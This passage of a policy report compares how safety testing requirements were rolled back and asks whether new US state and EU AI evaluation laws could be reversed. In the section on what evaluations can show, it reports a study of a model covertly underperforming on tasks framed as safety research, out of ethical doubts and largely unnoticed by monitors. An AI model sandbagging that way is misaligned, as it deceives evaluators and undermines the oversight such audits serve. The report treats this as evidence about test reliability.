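| Auditors' checks on controls | US statute and SEC rules | 1 to 2 | Delay, then exemption thresholds | Cost to small companies | Good data on fees, less on benefits | Lower fees; studies disagree about harm |
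| Chemical-plant audits | US agency rule | Under 1 | Delay, then rescission | Cost and security, later lack of data | None, as audits had not begun | Unknown |
| Vehicle inspections | US federal standard, then state laws | 9 | End of federal penalty, then state repeals | Cost to drivers, little benefit | Few studies in 1976, many by 2010 | No detectable rise in deaths |
| Bank stress tests | US statute and Fed rules | 8 | Higher threshold, fewer tests | Mid-sized banks endanger the system less | Filings that showed SVB's unusual funding | SVB failed, though a test would probably have missed the danger |
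| BSE tests on healthy cattle | EU regulation | 7 | Higher age limit, then voluntary | Receding disease, cost | Tens of millions of test results | Cases kept falling |
| AI test reports | US executive order | 1 | Revocation | Burden on innovation | One confidential survey | Unknown |
| AI in hiring and similar decisions, Colorado | State statute | 1 | Delay, then repeal | Compliance cost | None, as the duty had not begun | No assessments to study |
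| AI in hiring and similar decisions, EU | EU regulation | 2 | Delay | Late standards and guidance | Standards were visibly missing | Too early to know |

Most of the quick rollbacks came before the requirements had produced any results, but the cattle tests had produced seven years of results when officials first cut them.

The supplement rule lasted much longer than the others, but the FDA had seldom enforced it. The three AI requirements are too recent to have lasted ten years, so the table can't show that a requirement is safe from reversal after that long.

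### Stated reasons and likely causes

Cost was the most common reason for withdrawing or weakening a test. It explains the relief for small companies well, because attestation fees are a heavy burden for a company with few sales. It explains much less about the chemical plant audits, which made up only a small part of the savings EPA expected, or the federal AI reports, which also cost little. Both requirements were probably dropped mainly because they were in the same legal texts as provisions that opponents disliked more.

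Officials rarely cite industry pressure as a reason, but it is clearly documented in the cases of supplements, banks and Colorado's AI Act. Lobbying alone cannot explain which requirements are withdrawn or weakened, because firms lobby against many that survive. Supplement companies won partly because they persuaded their customers to write to Congress. Garages lobbied to keep vehicle inspections and still lost in several states.

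The research on vehicle inspections best supports the claim that a test doesn't work, but the timing of the repeals followed federal pressure and state budgets more closely than it followed the studies.

EPA lacks data on outside audits, partly because of its own earlier rescission. Colorado's legislators had no data either, and they repealed the impact assessments without emphasizing that lack.

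The stated reasons for a rollback match the likely causes most closely in the case of cattle tests. Officials said that BSE was receding, and the test results confirmed this. National governments also wanted to save money, but the savings became acceptable only because the disease had nearly disappeared. EPA similarly cited falling accident counts, but accidents at chemical plants are still far from rare.

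### How often laws are undone

A collection of reversals cannot show how common reversals are. The political scientists Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead tried to count repeals by the American Congress. No government publication lists them, so they searched historical newspapers and reference books, according to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation* (2015). Their article *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (2015) counted 89 major repeals from 1877 to 2012, or about 1.3 in each two-year Congress. Their 2020 book, *Congress in Reverse*, identifies 111 notable repeals over the same period, according to Washington Monthly's *Repeal-Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020).

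The repeals were studied with survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live with a disease. A law's risk of repeal rises for about ten years after the president signs it and then drops sharply. The risk is highest when the majority party is united and has just returned to power after a long time in the minority. For the Republicans who took over Congress in 1995, the model predicts that one standard deviation more unity would have roughly tripled the probability of repeal (a 208% increase). Tax laws and wartime laws are also more likely to be repealed, as are laws passed on one party's votes compared with laws that received the same total from both parties.

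Repeal is still unusual. Ragusa's later summary, *Undoing Past Policies*, reports that bills to repeal a law were the least likely to pass of the five types the two researchers compared over 60 years. Ragusa attributes this to repeal being a yes-or-no choice, whereas legislators can change the terms of a new law until enough of them agree.

That reasoning may explain why Congress usually narrows tests instead of abolishing them. Legislators who disagree about bank stress tests, for example, can bargain over the threshold. Most of the congressional rollbacks in the table would probably not count as repeals in this research, because the main law stayed in force.

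Partisanship also explains some cases much better than others. The rules on chemical plants and the AI reports changed with the party in the White House. *“Rollback Whiplash” and a Two-Year Presidency*, in The Regulatory Review, describes work by the legal scholars Noll and Revesz, who argue that the Biden administration used the same tools against its predecessor's rules as the first Trump administration had, perhaps as aggressively. But the Senate passed the supplement act unanimously, the 2018 banking act had votes from both parties, and only seven Colorado legislators voted against replacing the AI Act. Legislators of both parties may be willing to cut a test that costs some firms money and that few voters notice.

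Highly public campaigns for repeal mostly fail. Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, identify three major domestic repeal drives since 1900, which targeted Prohibition, a clause on union membership in the Taft–Hartley Act, and the Affordable Care Act (the 2010 health insurance law). Only the drive against Prohibition succeeded. But Scheffler (2024) found that Congress and the courts had repealed or scaled back several of the health law's most important provisions, some before they took effect and some "with remarkably little fanfare". Testing requirements are usually single provisions too, within laws that few people want to abolish.

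Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied government programmes instead of laws. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that their data covered all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003, and that cuts, changes and closures came faster when control of Congress switched parties. The political scientist Eric Patashnik summarised the rates in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank. In each of its first ten years, a programme has a 4% to 5% chance of changing substantially or ending, and a 1% chance of ending. Over a decade, that adds up to a 34% to 40% chance of major change or closure, and about a 10% chance of closure.

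These figures are at best a rough guide to safety tests. Many federal programmes pay people who will defend them, while safety tests cost firms money. Tests may therefore be more fragile than the average programme, but nobody seems to have counted them separately.

The most hopeful evidence that policies last comes from state referendums. Groff's *How long do policy changes matter* summarises a study of more than 800 state policies that voters narrowly passed or rejected since 1900. A hundred years later, just under 80% of those that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. A policy that won 51% of the vote is otherwise much like one that won 49%, so most of the gap is probably due to the vote itself.

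Groff counts a policy as surviving if some version of it remains. By that measure, auditors' checks on company controls have survived since 2002, despite the exemptions. The referendum results are compatible with the programme figures because a law can last for a century while officials reduce what it requires. Groff also found signs that policies persist less when they are easier to adjust, as taxes are, and most tests have a threshold or frequency that is easy to adjust.

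### Why some reforms last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik examines which reforms survive by following six that served the general public without strong interest groups behind them, including the 1990s changes to federal purchasing. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, concludes from the book that reforms last best if they change institutions or the way officials make policy. In the interview, Patashnik added that a reform is safer if it creates groups with a stake in it, leads firms to make investments that they cannot easily reverse, and divides its opponents. It is a warning sign if a policy spreads its benefits thinly over many people while imposing large, early losses on a few.

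Most of the requirements in the table had that warning sign and few of the protections. Nobody sees the accidents that a working test prevents, so the people it protects have little reason to defend it. Firms can also easily stop paying for a yearly check, as most of the companies that the SEC exempted from attestation in 2020 did.

Six case studies cannot show how much each protection matters. Vehicle inspections also fit the theory poorly, because garages had a stake in them and most states still dropped them.

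In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, the law professor John Coffee (2012) describes a "Regulatory Sine Curve" in financial rules. After a crash, public anger lets politicians pass reforms that the industry would normally block. Public attention then moves elsewhere, agencies write weak rules and enforce them timidly, and legislators cut the law back. Coffee borrows the explanation from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small, well-funded groups usually beat large, scattered ones.

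Coffee returned to the subject just after the first big cuts to the post-crisis rules had passed. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) traces the pattern back to the South Sea Bubble, a British share price collapse in 1720, and includes auditors' checks and the new stress-test threshold among its examples. Coffee concedes that the checks cost smaller companies too much and that $50 billion was probably too low a threshold for banks, but warns that $250 billion may be too high. The mortgage lender Countrywide, which helped cause the 2008 crisis, had assets between those two figures, as did SVB when it failed in 2023.

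Auditors' checks and bank stress tests fit Coffee's curve well. The cattle tests also went from a scare to a strict rule to gradual relaxation, but the falling number of cases explains the relaxation better than public forgetting does. The AI rules in Colorado and Europe do not fit, because legislators adopted them without a crash or comparable disaster and weakened them before they took effect. The curve also offers little help in predicting when a reform will fade. By Coffee's own account, the American securities laws of the 1930s lasted about 50 years before serious cuts, while the post-2008 law lasted only a few.

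Coffee expected reversals to be slower in Europe, since no single party can take control of the EU as it can of Congress. The cattle tests support this, as officials cut them in steps over several years. The 2026 delay to the AI Act does not fit the pattern, because the Commission proposed it less than two years after the Act became law and the institutions agreed within months.

Groff and Coffee also disagree about public attention. Groff thinks policies last because people stop thinking about them after the vote, while Coffee thinks reforms fade for the same reason. Both could be right about different policies. A firm that pays for an audit every year keeps thinking about it after the public has stopped, whereas a policy that costs nobody much can remain in place unnoticed.

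### Drug trials

Since 1962, American drug companies have had to prove that a new medicine is effective as well as safe. STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs* recounts that Congress asked for "substantial evidence", which the FDA took to mean two adequate and well-controlled clinical trials. The effectiveness requirement has lasted longer than any other test in the table except some states' vehicle inspections, but Congress loosened it in 1997 by letting the FDA accept one trial backed by other evidence. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* notes that the law has not required two trials since then.

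In February 2026 two FDA leaders made one pivotal trial, instead of two, the default for drug approval. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) accept that a second trial guards against chance results. Of 10,000 drugs that do nothing, about 250 would pass one trial by chance and only about 6 would pass two. They argue that laboratory evidence about how a drug works now provides some of that protection, and that a single trial costs $30 million to $150 million. The FDA can still require two trials where the evidence is weaker.

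Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre for about 20 years, told reporters that the change made sense (WTTW, *FDA Will Drop Two-Study Requirement for New Drug Approvals*, 2026). Other former officials worried about how the agency had developed and announced it (Al-Faruque, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, 2026). The agency set out the approach in revised draft guidance in June and took comments until 22 September (Mondaq, *FDA Revises Draft Guidance On Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness*, 2026).

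Even the cheapest of these trials costs about 300 times as much as the average outside audit at a chemical plant would have cost, so a test can survive despite a high price. Several features probably helped drug trials to survive. They take place before a drug goes on general sale, so a company usually has few existing customers to rally, whereas supplement makers could warn millions of people that the FDA wanted to take away their vitamins. Each trial also produces a result that anyone can understand, and when a drug fails, people can see why the test was needed. Companies that earn approval also benefit because the requirement keeps untested rivals off the market.

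The wording of the law also gave companies less reason to seek repeal. Congress required proof without fixing the number of trials, so the FDA could respond to complaints about cost by asking for less evidence. But the same wording lets the agency reduce the requirement substantially without a vote in Congress.

### Children's products

Companies recalled millions of toys in 2007, many of them because of lead paint. The next year Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act by 424 votes to 1 in the House and 89 to 3 in the Senate. The act requires makers and importers of products for children aged 12 or under to have samples tested by an outside laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts, and to certify, based on those tests, that the product complies.

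Craft toymakers protested almost at once that the law would force them to close, because a laboratory charges much the same to test a toy whether the maker sells 50 or 100,000 of them. Tests that cost $500, for example, add $10 to the cost of each toy in a batch of 50 and half a cent in a batch of 100,000. Within six months the commission suspended enforcement of many of the testing rules, and it extended some of those suspensions to the end of 2011.

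In August 2011 Congress amended the law to exempt ordinary books from outside testing, give relief to very small manufacturers and tell the commission to look for ways to cut testing costs. Small manufacturers still had to pay for tests for the most serious hazards, such as lead paint and unsafe cribs. The main requirement remains in force 18 years after Congress adopted it.

Children's product testing was weakened as early as the chemical audits were, but it survived. Every parent understands the hazard, and almost nobody in Congress had voted against the law, so neither party had much to gain by attacking it. The fiercest opponents made few toys, so exempting them from some tests reduced protection only slightly. A measurement of lead in paint is also easier to check than an auditor's opinion of a refinery.

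Exempting small firms does not always settle a dispute. Congress and the SEC gave small companies similar relief from auditors' checks, and the SEC now proposes to exempt companies worth almost $2 billion. One possible reason is that Congress wrote the size limits for small toymakers into the statute but tied the exemption from auditors' checks to filing categories that the SEC can redefine.

### Which conditions predict a reversal

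This comparison includes drug trials and toy tests because those requirements survived, so they can weaken a theory about reversals more easily than they can prove one. Together with the eight cases and the wider research, they support some conditions for reversal more strongly than others.

| Condition | Evidence for | Evidence against or missing | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requirement is less than ten years old | Studies of repeals and of federal programmes; most cases | Some cases are too young to show anything else | Strong |
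| One official or agency can change it | AI reports, chemical audits, cattle tests | The FDA eased drug trials but did not end them | Strong on how easily it can happen, weaker on how often |
| The other party has taken power | Studies of Congress; chemical audits, AI reports | Both parties backed the cuts for supplements, banks and Colorado's AI Act | Strong for rules and orders, weak for the statutes here |
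| The duty has not yet begun | Chemical audits, Colorado, small companies' audits | Toy testing survived early delays | Moderate |
| A few firms pay and the public benefits | Patashnik and Coffee; supplements, banks | Drug trials survived; vehicle inspections fell although drivers paid | Weak on its own |
| It shares a text with costlier or less popular rules | Chemical audits, AI reports | No one has measured this | Two cases, by inference |
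| The hazard has measurably receded | Cattle tests | Accidents also fell at chemical plants, but many remain | One case |
| An outside authority stops insisting on it | Vehicle inspections | The states that inspected by choice may differ in other ways | One case, many states |

A requirement that one person can repeal may still last. Groff mentions research finding that presidents' executive orders are repealed even less often than other policies. Most orders probably survive because no later president objects to them. A weak legal instrument therefore does little harm by itself, but it lets someone in power who wants the requirement gone repeal it without delay.

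The evidence on delays has a similar gap, because nobody has listed the safety rules that governments postponed and later enforced without fuss. Toy testing is one example, and there may be many more. Until someone counts them, the evidence supports treating a delay as a warning sign, but not estimating the probability of repeal.

Vehicle inspections are a single case, but one that includes 32 separate decisions. States that began inspecting under federal pressure repealed far more often than those with older programmes. If the two groups were equally likely to repeal, a gap that wide would occur by chance only about one time in 500. The older programmes may have lasted because residents had chosen them, or because they were more useful in a region with long winters and old cars. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that a test imposed from above needs continued pressure from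 above, at least until local officials and residents have their own reasons to keep it.

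## Whether AI evaluation requirements could be reversed

Governments could well reverse AI evaluation requirements, especially in the United States, where the only law that makes frontier AI developers hire outside auditors will not impose that duty until 2028. The American laws are safer from reversal than most of the requirements in the earlier cases because they mainly burden a few rich companies, some of which support the laws. But nobody knows how well the audits will work, and weak audits would give opponents a good argument for repeal.

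### The duties in December 2026

The EU's AI Act imposes the strictest testing duty in force, which applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. In the United States, the duties come from state laws in California, New York and Illinois, which regulate models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These laws target catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident.

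California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law sets no standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess these risks. According to another Assembly analysis, an earlier version required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators dropped the audits, and Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law.

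The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators helped assess each new model, but does not require them to hire any. The bill originally required yearly audits, but legislators removed that requirement before passing it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The governor then negotiated the removal of a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and a cut in the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

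Illinois went further in July 2026. The General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and to publish the audit report, with secrets removed. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, including whether it has followed its own framework.

The Massachusetts Senate passed a stronger provision the same month, as part of an economic development bill. *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment to that bill, would require a compliance audit every year and an independent evaluation of the models themselves at least every 120 days. If a developer's framework promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 60% on a test of knowledge about biological weapons, an auditor in Illinois would check that the developer ran the test and kept its promise. An evaluator in Massachusetts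 could also conclude that the questions were too easy or that 60% was too high.

A Massachusetts bill would make evaluators' findings public, but the state could not use them to stop a model's development, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). The provision may not become law. The House version of the bill has no AI provisions, and negotiators from the two chambers had been working on the bill since 30 July, Mendelsohn (2026) reported on 6 December in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. The bill lapses if the chambers do not agree by 5 January 2027.

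In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft Great American AI Act in June. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would require twice-yearly audits for developers with revenue above $500 million and bar states from regulating how companies build models for three years. In July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which the Office of Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying* says would make the largest developers publish safety frameworks and submit to independent audits. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress does not pass it before the new members take their seats in January.

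| Place | Status in December 2026 | What developers must do themselves | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | In force | Test the most capable models | The Commission may test models |
| California | In force | Publish whether and how they assess catastrophic risk | None required |
| New York | In force from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | None required, but developers must disclose any |
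| Illinois | Enacted, with most duties from 2028 | Much the same as in California | Yearly compliance audit |
| Massachusetts | Passed by the Senate only | Also publish a risk report every 180 days | Yearly compliance audit, and an evaluation at least every 120 days |
| US Congress (FRONTIER Act) | Introduced | Publish a safety framework | Independent audits |

### How the conditions for reversal apply

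The state requirements are in statutes, so no governor can end them alone, as President Trump did with the federal reporting duty. They also had wide support, with the Illinois bill passing 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. But Colorado repealed an AI statute within two years, and Illinois legislators have given opponents time to attempt the same. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reported that they moved the bill's start date from 2027 to 2028.

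Congress is a bigger threat to the state laws than the state legislatures are, because one federal act could override all of them. So far, attempts to pass a ban on state AI regulation have failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban from a larger bill, and a later attempt to attach one to the defence budget was also unsuccessful. A ban combined with federal audits, as in the June draft, has a better chance of passing, because supporters of testing would get the audits in return. But if Congress later weakened those audits, the states could not replace them with their own requirements while the ban lasted.

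Few developers are large enough to face the heavier duties, probably no more than the 15 that the Commerce Department expected its reporting rule to cover. A group of rich firms that small can easily organise to lobby. But small businesses, from toymakers to Colorado start-ups, have been the most sympathetic opponents of tests, and these laws mostly spare them. In Illinois, a coalition of start-ups called the audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). Such a firm is very unlikely to have $500 million in revenue.

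The large companies also disagree, which makes it harder for them to lobby together. Anthropic supports the Massachusetts evaluations, and The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that other big technology firms do not.

The audits should cost little compared with revenue. A $5 million audit would cost more than 20 times the median rise in fees that GAO found when companies lost their exemption from auditors' checks, but it would still be only about 1% of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million line. The fines are a weaker part of the design. The maximum penalty in Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026), so a developer that did not mind the bad publicity might find it cheaper to skip a $5 million audit and pay the fine.

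Delay would worry companies more than fees. OpenAI told Bloomberg that the Massachusetts reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks legislators fear. However, the Senate amendment does not require developers to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. Preparing for evaluators three times a year would take staff time, and a company might choose to postpone a release after a bad report.

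Auditors will have a financial interest in keeping the audits. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the House, said that both small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. Their interest will give the audits some protection, but the case of garages and vehicle inspections suggests that it won't be much.

AI has already caused some visible harm. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by researchers led by Scott Singer, notes that models have exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. These incidents help explain why states have adopted rules without a disaster on the scale of Enron, but they are much smaller than the catastrophes the state laws aim to prevent.

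The weakest point of AI evaluation rules is the lack of data on whether they work. Nobody has carried out an audit under the Illinois law, and the first will come more than a year from now. Opponents of the chemical plant audits twice used a similar lack of data to argue against them.

### What an evaluation can show

An evaluation can prove that a model can do something dangerous, because the testers can watch it do it. Proving that a model is safe is much harder. If a model never misbehaves in 300 trials, testers can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves less than about 1% of the time (three divided by 300, the same arithmetic that sets the sample size for BSE tests). A model that handles a million similar tasks a day could still misbehave up to 10,000 times daily. Even this limit assumes that the test resembles real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

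In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR thought this was probably right, but mostly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its own methods would reveal a higher risk.

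METR's review is good evidence that outside reviewers can add useful information. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. But METR could offer only a best guess, which will become less useful as models improve. If a model is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, last year's evaluation is weak evidence that this year's model is safe.

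Models may also score below their ability on a test. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 16% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as work on AI capabilities, but only about 10% when the same kind of task was presented as safety research. The model did not reveal that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. OpenAI linked the gap to the model's ethical doubts about the work, so it may not appear in other kinds of test. Still, if a model can hide its ability in a test of hacking or weapons knowledge, evaluators may wrongly report that it is harmless. OpenAI found the problem by comparing matched tasks, a method outside evaluators could copy.

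Evaluations can still change what a company does. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The decision was voluntary and based on the company's own tests, so it doesn't show that a legal requirement for evaluations would be useful.

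### How a weak test could discredit the rule

Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audits to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and windscreen wipers. Fowler meant this as praise for a manageable rule, but many states have abolished car inspections, partly for lack of proof that they work. An AI compliance audit could similarly find missing documents and late reports every year without making a dangerous model less likely.

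The Illinois audits also depend on how good each company's framework is. A company whose framework promises little can easily comply with it, and is allowed to weaken it if it publishes a justification within 30 days. Suppose a developer with a vague framework passes its audit, and a few months later its model helps someone attack a power grid. Legislators might respond with a stricter test, as Congress did after Enron. Or they might decide that the audits were worthless, and the developer could point out that it had obeyed the law.

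Opponents would probably argue, as the technology trade group TechNet already has, that auditors in Illinois would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. EU lawmakers cited missing standards as a reason for delaying their rules on high-risk AI. If good standards for auditing AI developers do not exist by late 2027, Illinois legislators will also be asked for a delay.

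Supporters will also struggle to prove that the audits prevent catastrophes. There are far too few large AI developers for the kind of randomised trial that could test audits at chemical plants. With so few companies and such rare disasters, neither a decade without a catastrophe nor a single catastrophe would be more than weak evidence of whether the audits work. Any fair judgement has to rest on something evaluators can count more often, such as the flaws they find.

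### Is AI different?

AI's importance to national security might protect its evaluation requirements better than the other cases suggest. Officials want to know what a new model can do before criminals or foreign governments use it, and the Trump administration returned to testing within 18 months of revoking President Biden's order. Their interest in security will probably preserve some form of government testing, but it does not require public audits or a legal duty to test. Companies can also cite security to oppose the rules, as OpenAI does when it warns that evaluations would delay defensive tools.

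Voters are worried about AI too. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), published by the AI policy outlet Transformer, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely after the November elections. Campaign groups that favour safety rules did well in those elections, and the industry's groups did badly. The article also found that AI decided few races outside local contests and ballot measures. According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates talked about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Few voters are likely to notice if a state quietly changes the scope of an audit.

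Several AI developers have asked for rules, which very few chemical companies or banks did. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois audits. Such support makes it hard for legislators to call a rule ruinous to the companies that must follow it.

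But companies may support a mild rule to avoid a stricter one. OpenAI prefers the Illinois model to the Massachusetts one, and wants states to adopt a uniform standard. In late September, AI executives met President Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). A company could sincerely hold both positions, since it can accept audits while preferring to design them itself. This support is also largely untested, because no developer has yet had to publish a bad audit under the Illinois law.

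AI changes much faster than cars or cattle, which makes its rules more fragile. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that only a handful of models now exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the threshold stays the same, ordinary models will eventually pass it, and companies will have a fair argument for raising it. The SEC is making a similar argument about auditors' checks.

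The threshold can also miss dangerous models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the year's Claude models, including some of the leading ones, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Critics can call a rule pointless if it skips many of the best models. Legislators therefore have to keep updating the threshold, and each update gives opponents a chance to weaken the rest of the law. A threshold based on what a model can do would need updating less often, but someone would have to test a model to know whether it exceeds the threshold.

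### Making a requirement last

Legislators can make a rollback harder by putting the duty to test in a statute and leaving the details to an agency, as Congress did with drug trials. For AI, a statute could require an independent evaluation of each major model and let an agency decide which tests to use. The agency could then drop an outdated test without ending the requirement, though an agency opposed to the requirement could also choose very easy tests.

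A state statute can also guard against weak federal rules. In Illinois, developers may follow a federal law instead of the state's, but only if the federal law requires outside audits at least as strict. A different Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted "overlapping" requirements. Such a clause could replace a strong state rule with a much weaker federal one. Neither version could stop Congress from overriding the state law outright.

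Collecting data from the first audit onward may be the most useful safeguard, since lack of evidence has been a common weakness. States could record how often evaluators found a serious problem that the developer had missed or not disclosed, and whether the developer fixed it. After each incident, they could check whether evaluators had warned of it. A second evaluator could also repeat a random sample of the tests, as engineers did in Gujarat. These data would show whether the audits were finding anything, though not how many catastrophes they prevented.

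The Massachusetts provision would produce some of this data, because evaluators would have to state whether they disagreed with the developer's risk report. Starting in 2029, Illinois will publish a yearly report with anonymised incidents and suggested changes to the law, but the act does not specifically require the report to cover what the audits found.

Regular reviews are now common in these laws. New York's report starts in 2028, and California's Department of Technology must advise legislators every year on whether to update the law's definitions (Goodwin, 2025). Reviews help keep thresholds current, but they protect the duty itself only if someone also collects results. Otherwise, reviewers will hear mostly from companies about costs.

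Auditors need supervision as well. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits of frontier developers could become a formality unless the auditors meet high standards. Illinois bans auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and forbids payment that depends on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement that led to false reports in Gujarat.

Massachusetts would go further. Its attorney general would set qualifications for evaluators, could publish ratings based partly on how often they had found real risks, and could arrange pooled funding so that developers would not have to pay evaluators directly. Pooled funding would address the main problem in Gujarat, though developers would still choose their evaluators.

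California is setting rules for AI auditors before it requires any audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that from 2029 anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register, keep records for ten years and stay independent of the client. This order avoids the EU's problem of starting a duty before the assessors are ready. The registered auditors could have few clients, although some companies may want an audit because it may help them defend themselves in court. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed the California laws, arguing that separate state standards would add to the confusion. That objection would be weaker if the states accepted one another's auditors.

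### When reversal is a good thing

Making a test hard to remove is a mistake if the test is bad. Europe seems to have lost little when it stopped testing healthy cattle for BSE, and AI tests may become outdated much sooner. A bad AI test could do harm by reassuring the public about a dangerous model or by using up the time of the few people able to find real problems. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

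A sunset clause would force legislators to reconsider a test and encourage its supporters to gather evidence, since they would have to win a vote to keep it. But opponents would only have to block that vote, and stopping a bill is usually much easier than passing one. Legislators who want a fair trial should therefore base the expiry date on when results will arrive. If a clause ended the Illinois audits three years after the governor signed the act, they would stop in July 2029, when developers might have published only one round of reports. If the audits ran until the end of 2032, legislators would have about five rounds to judge. They could also decide in advance what kind of incident would bring the audits back.
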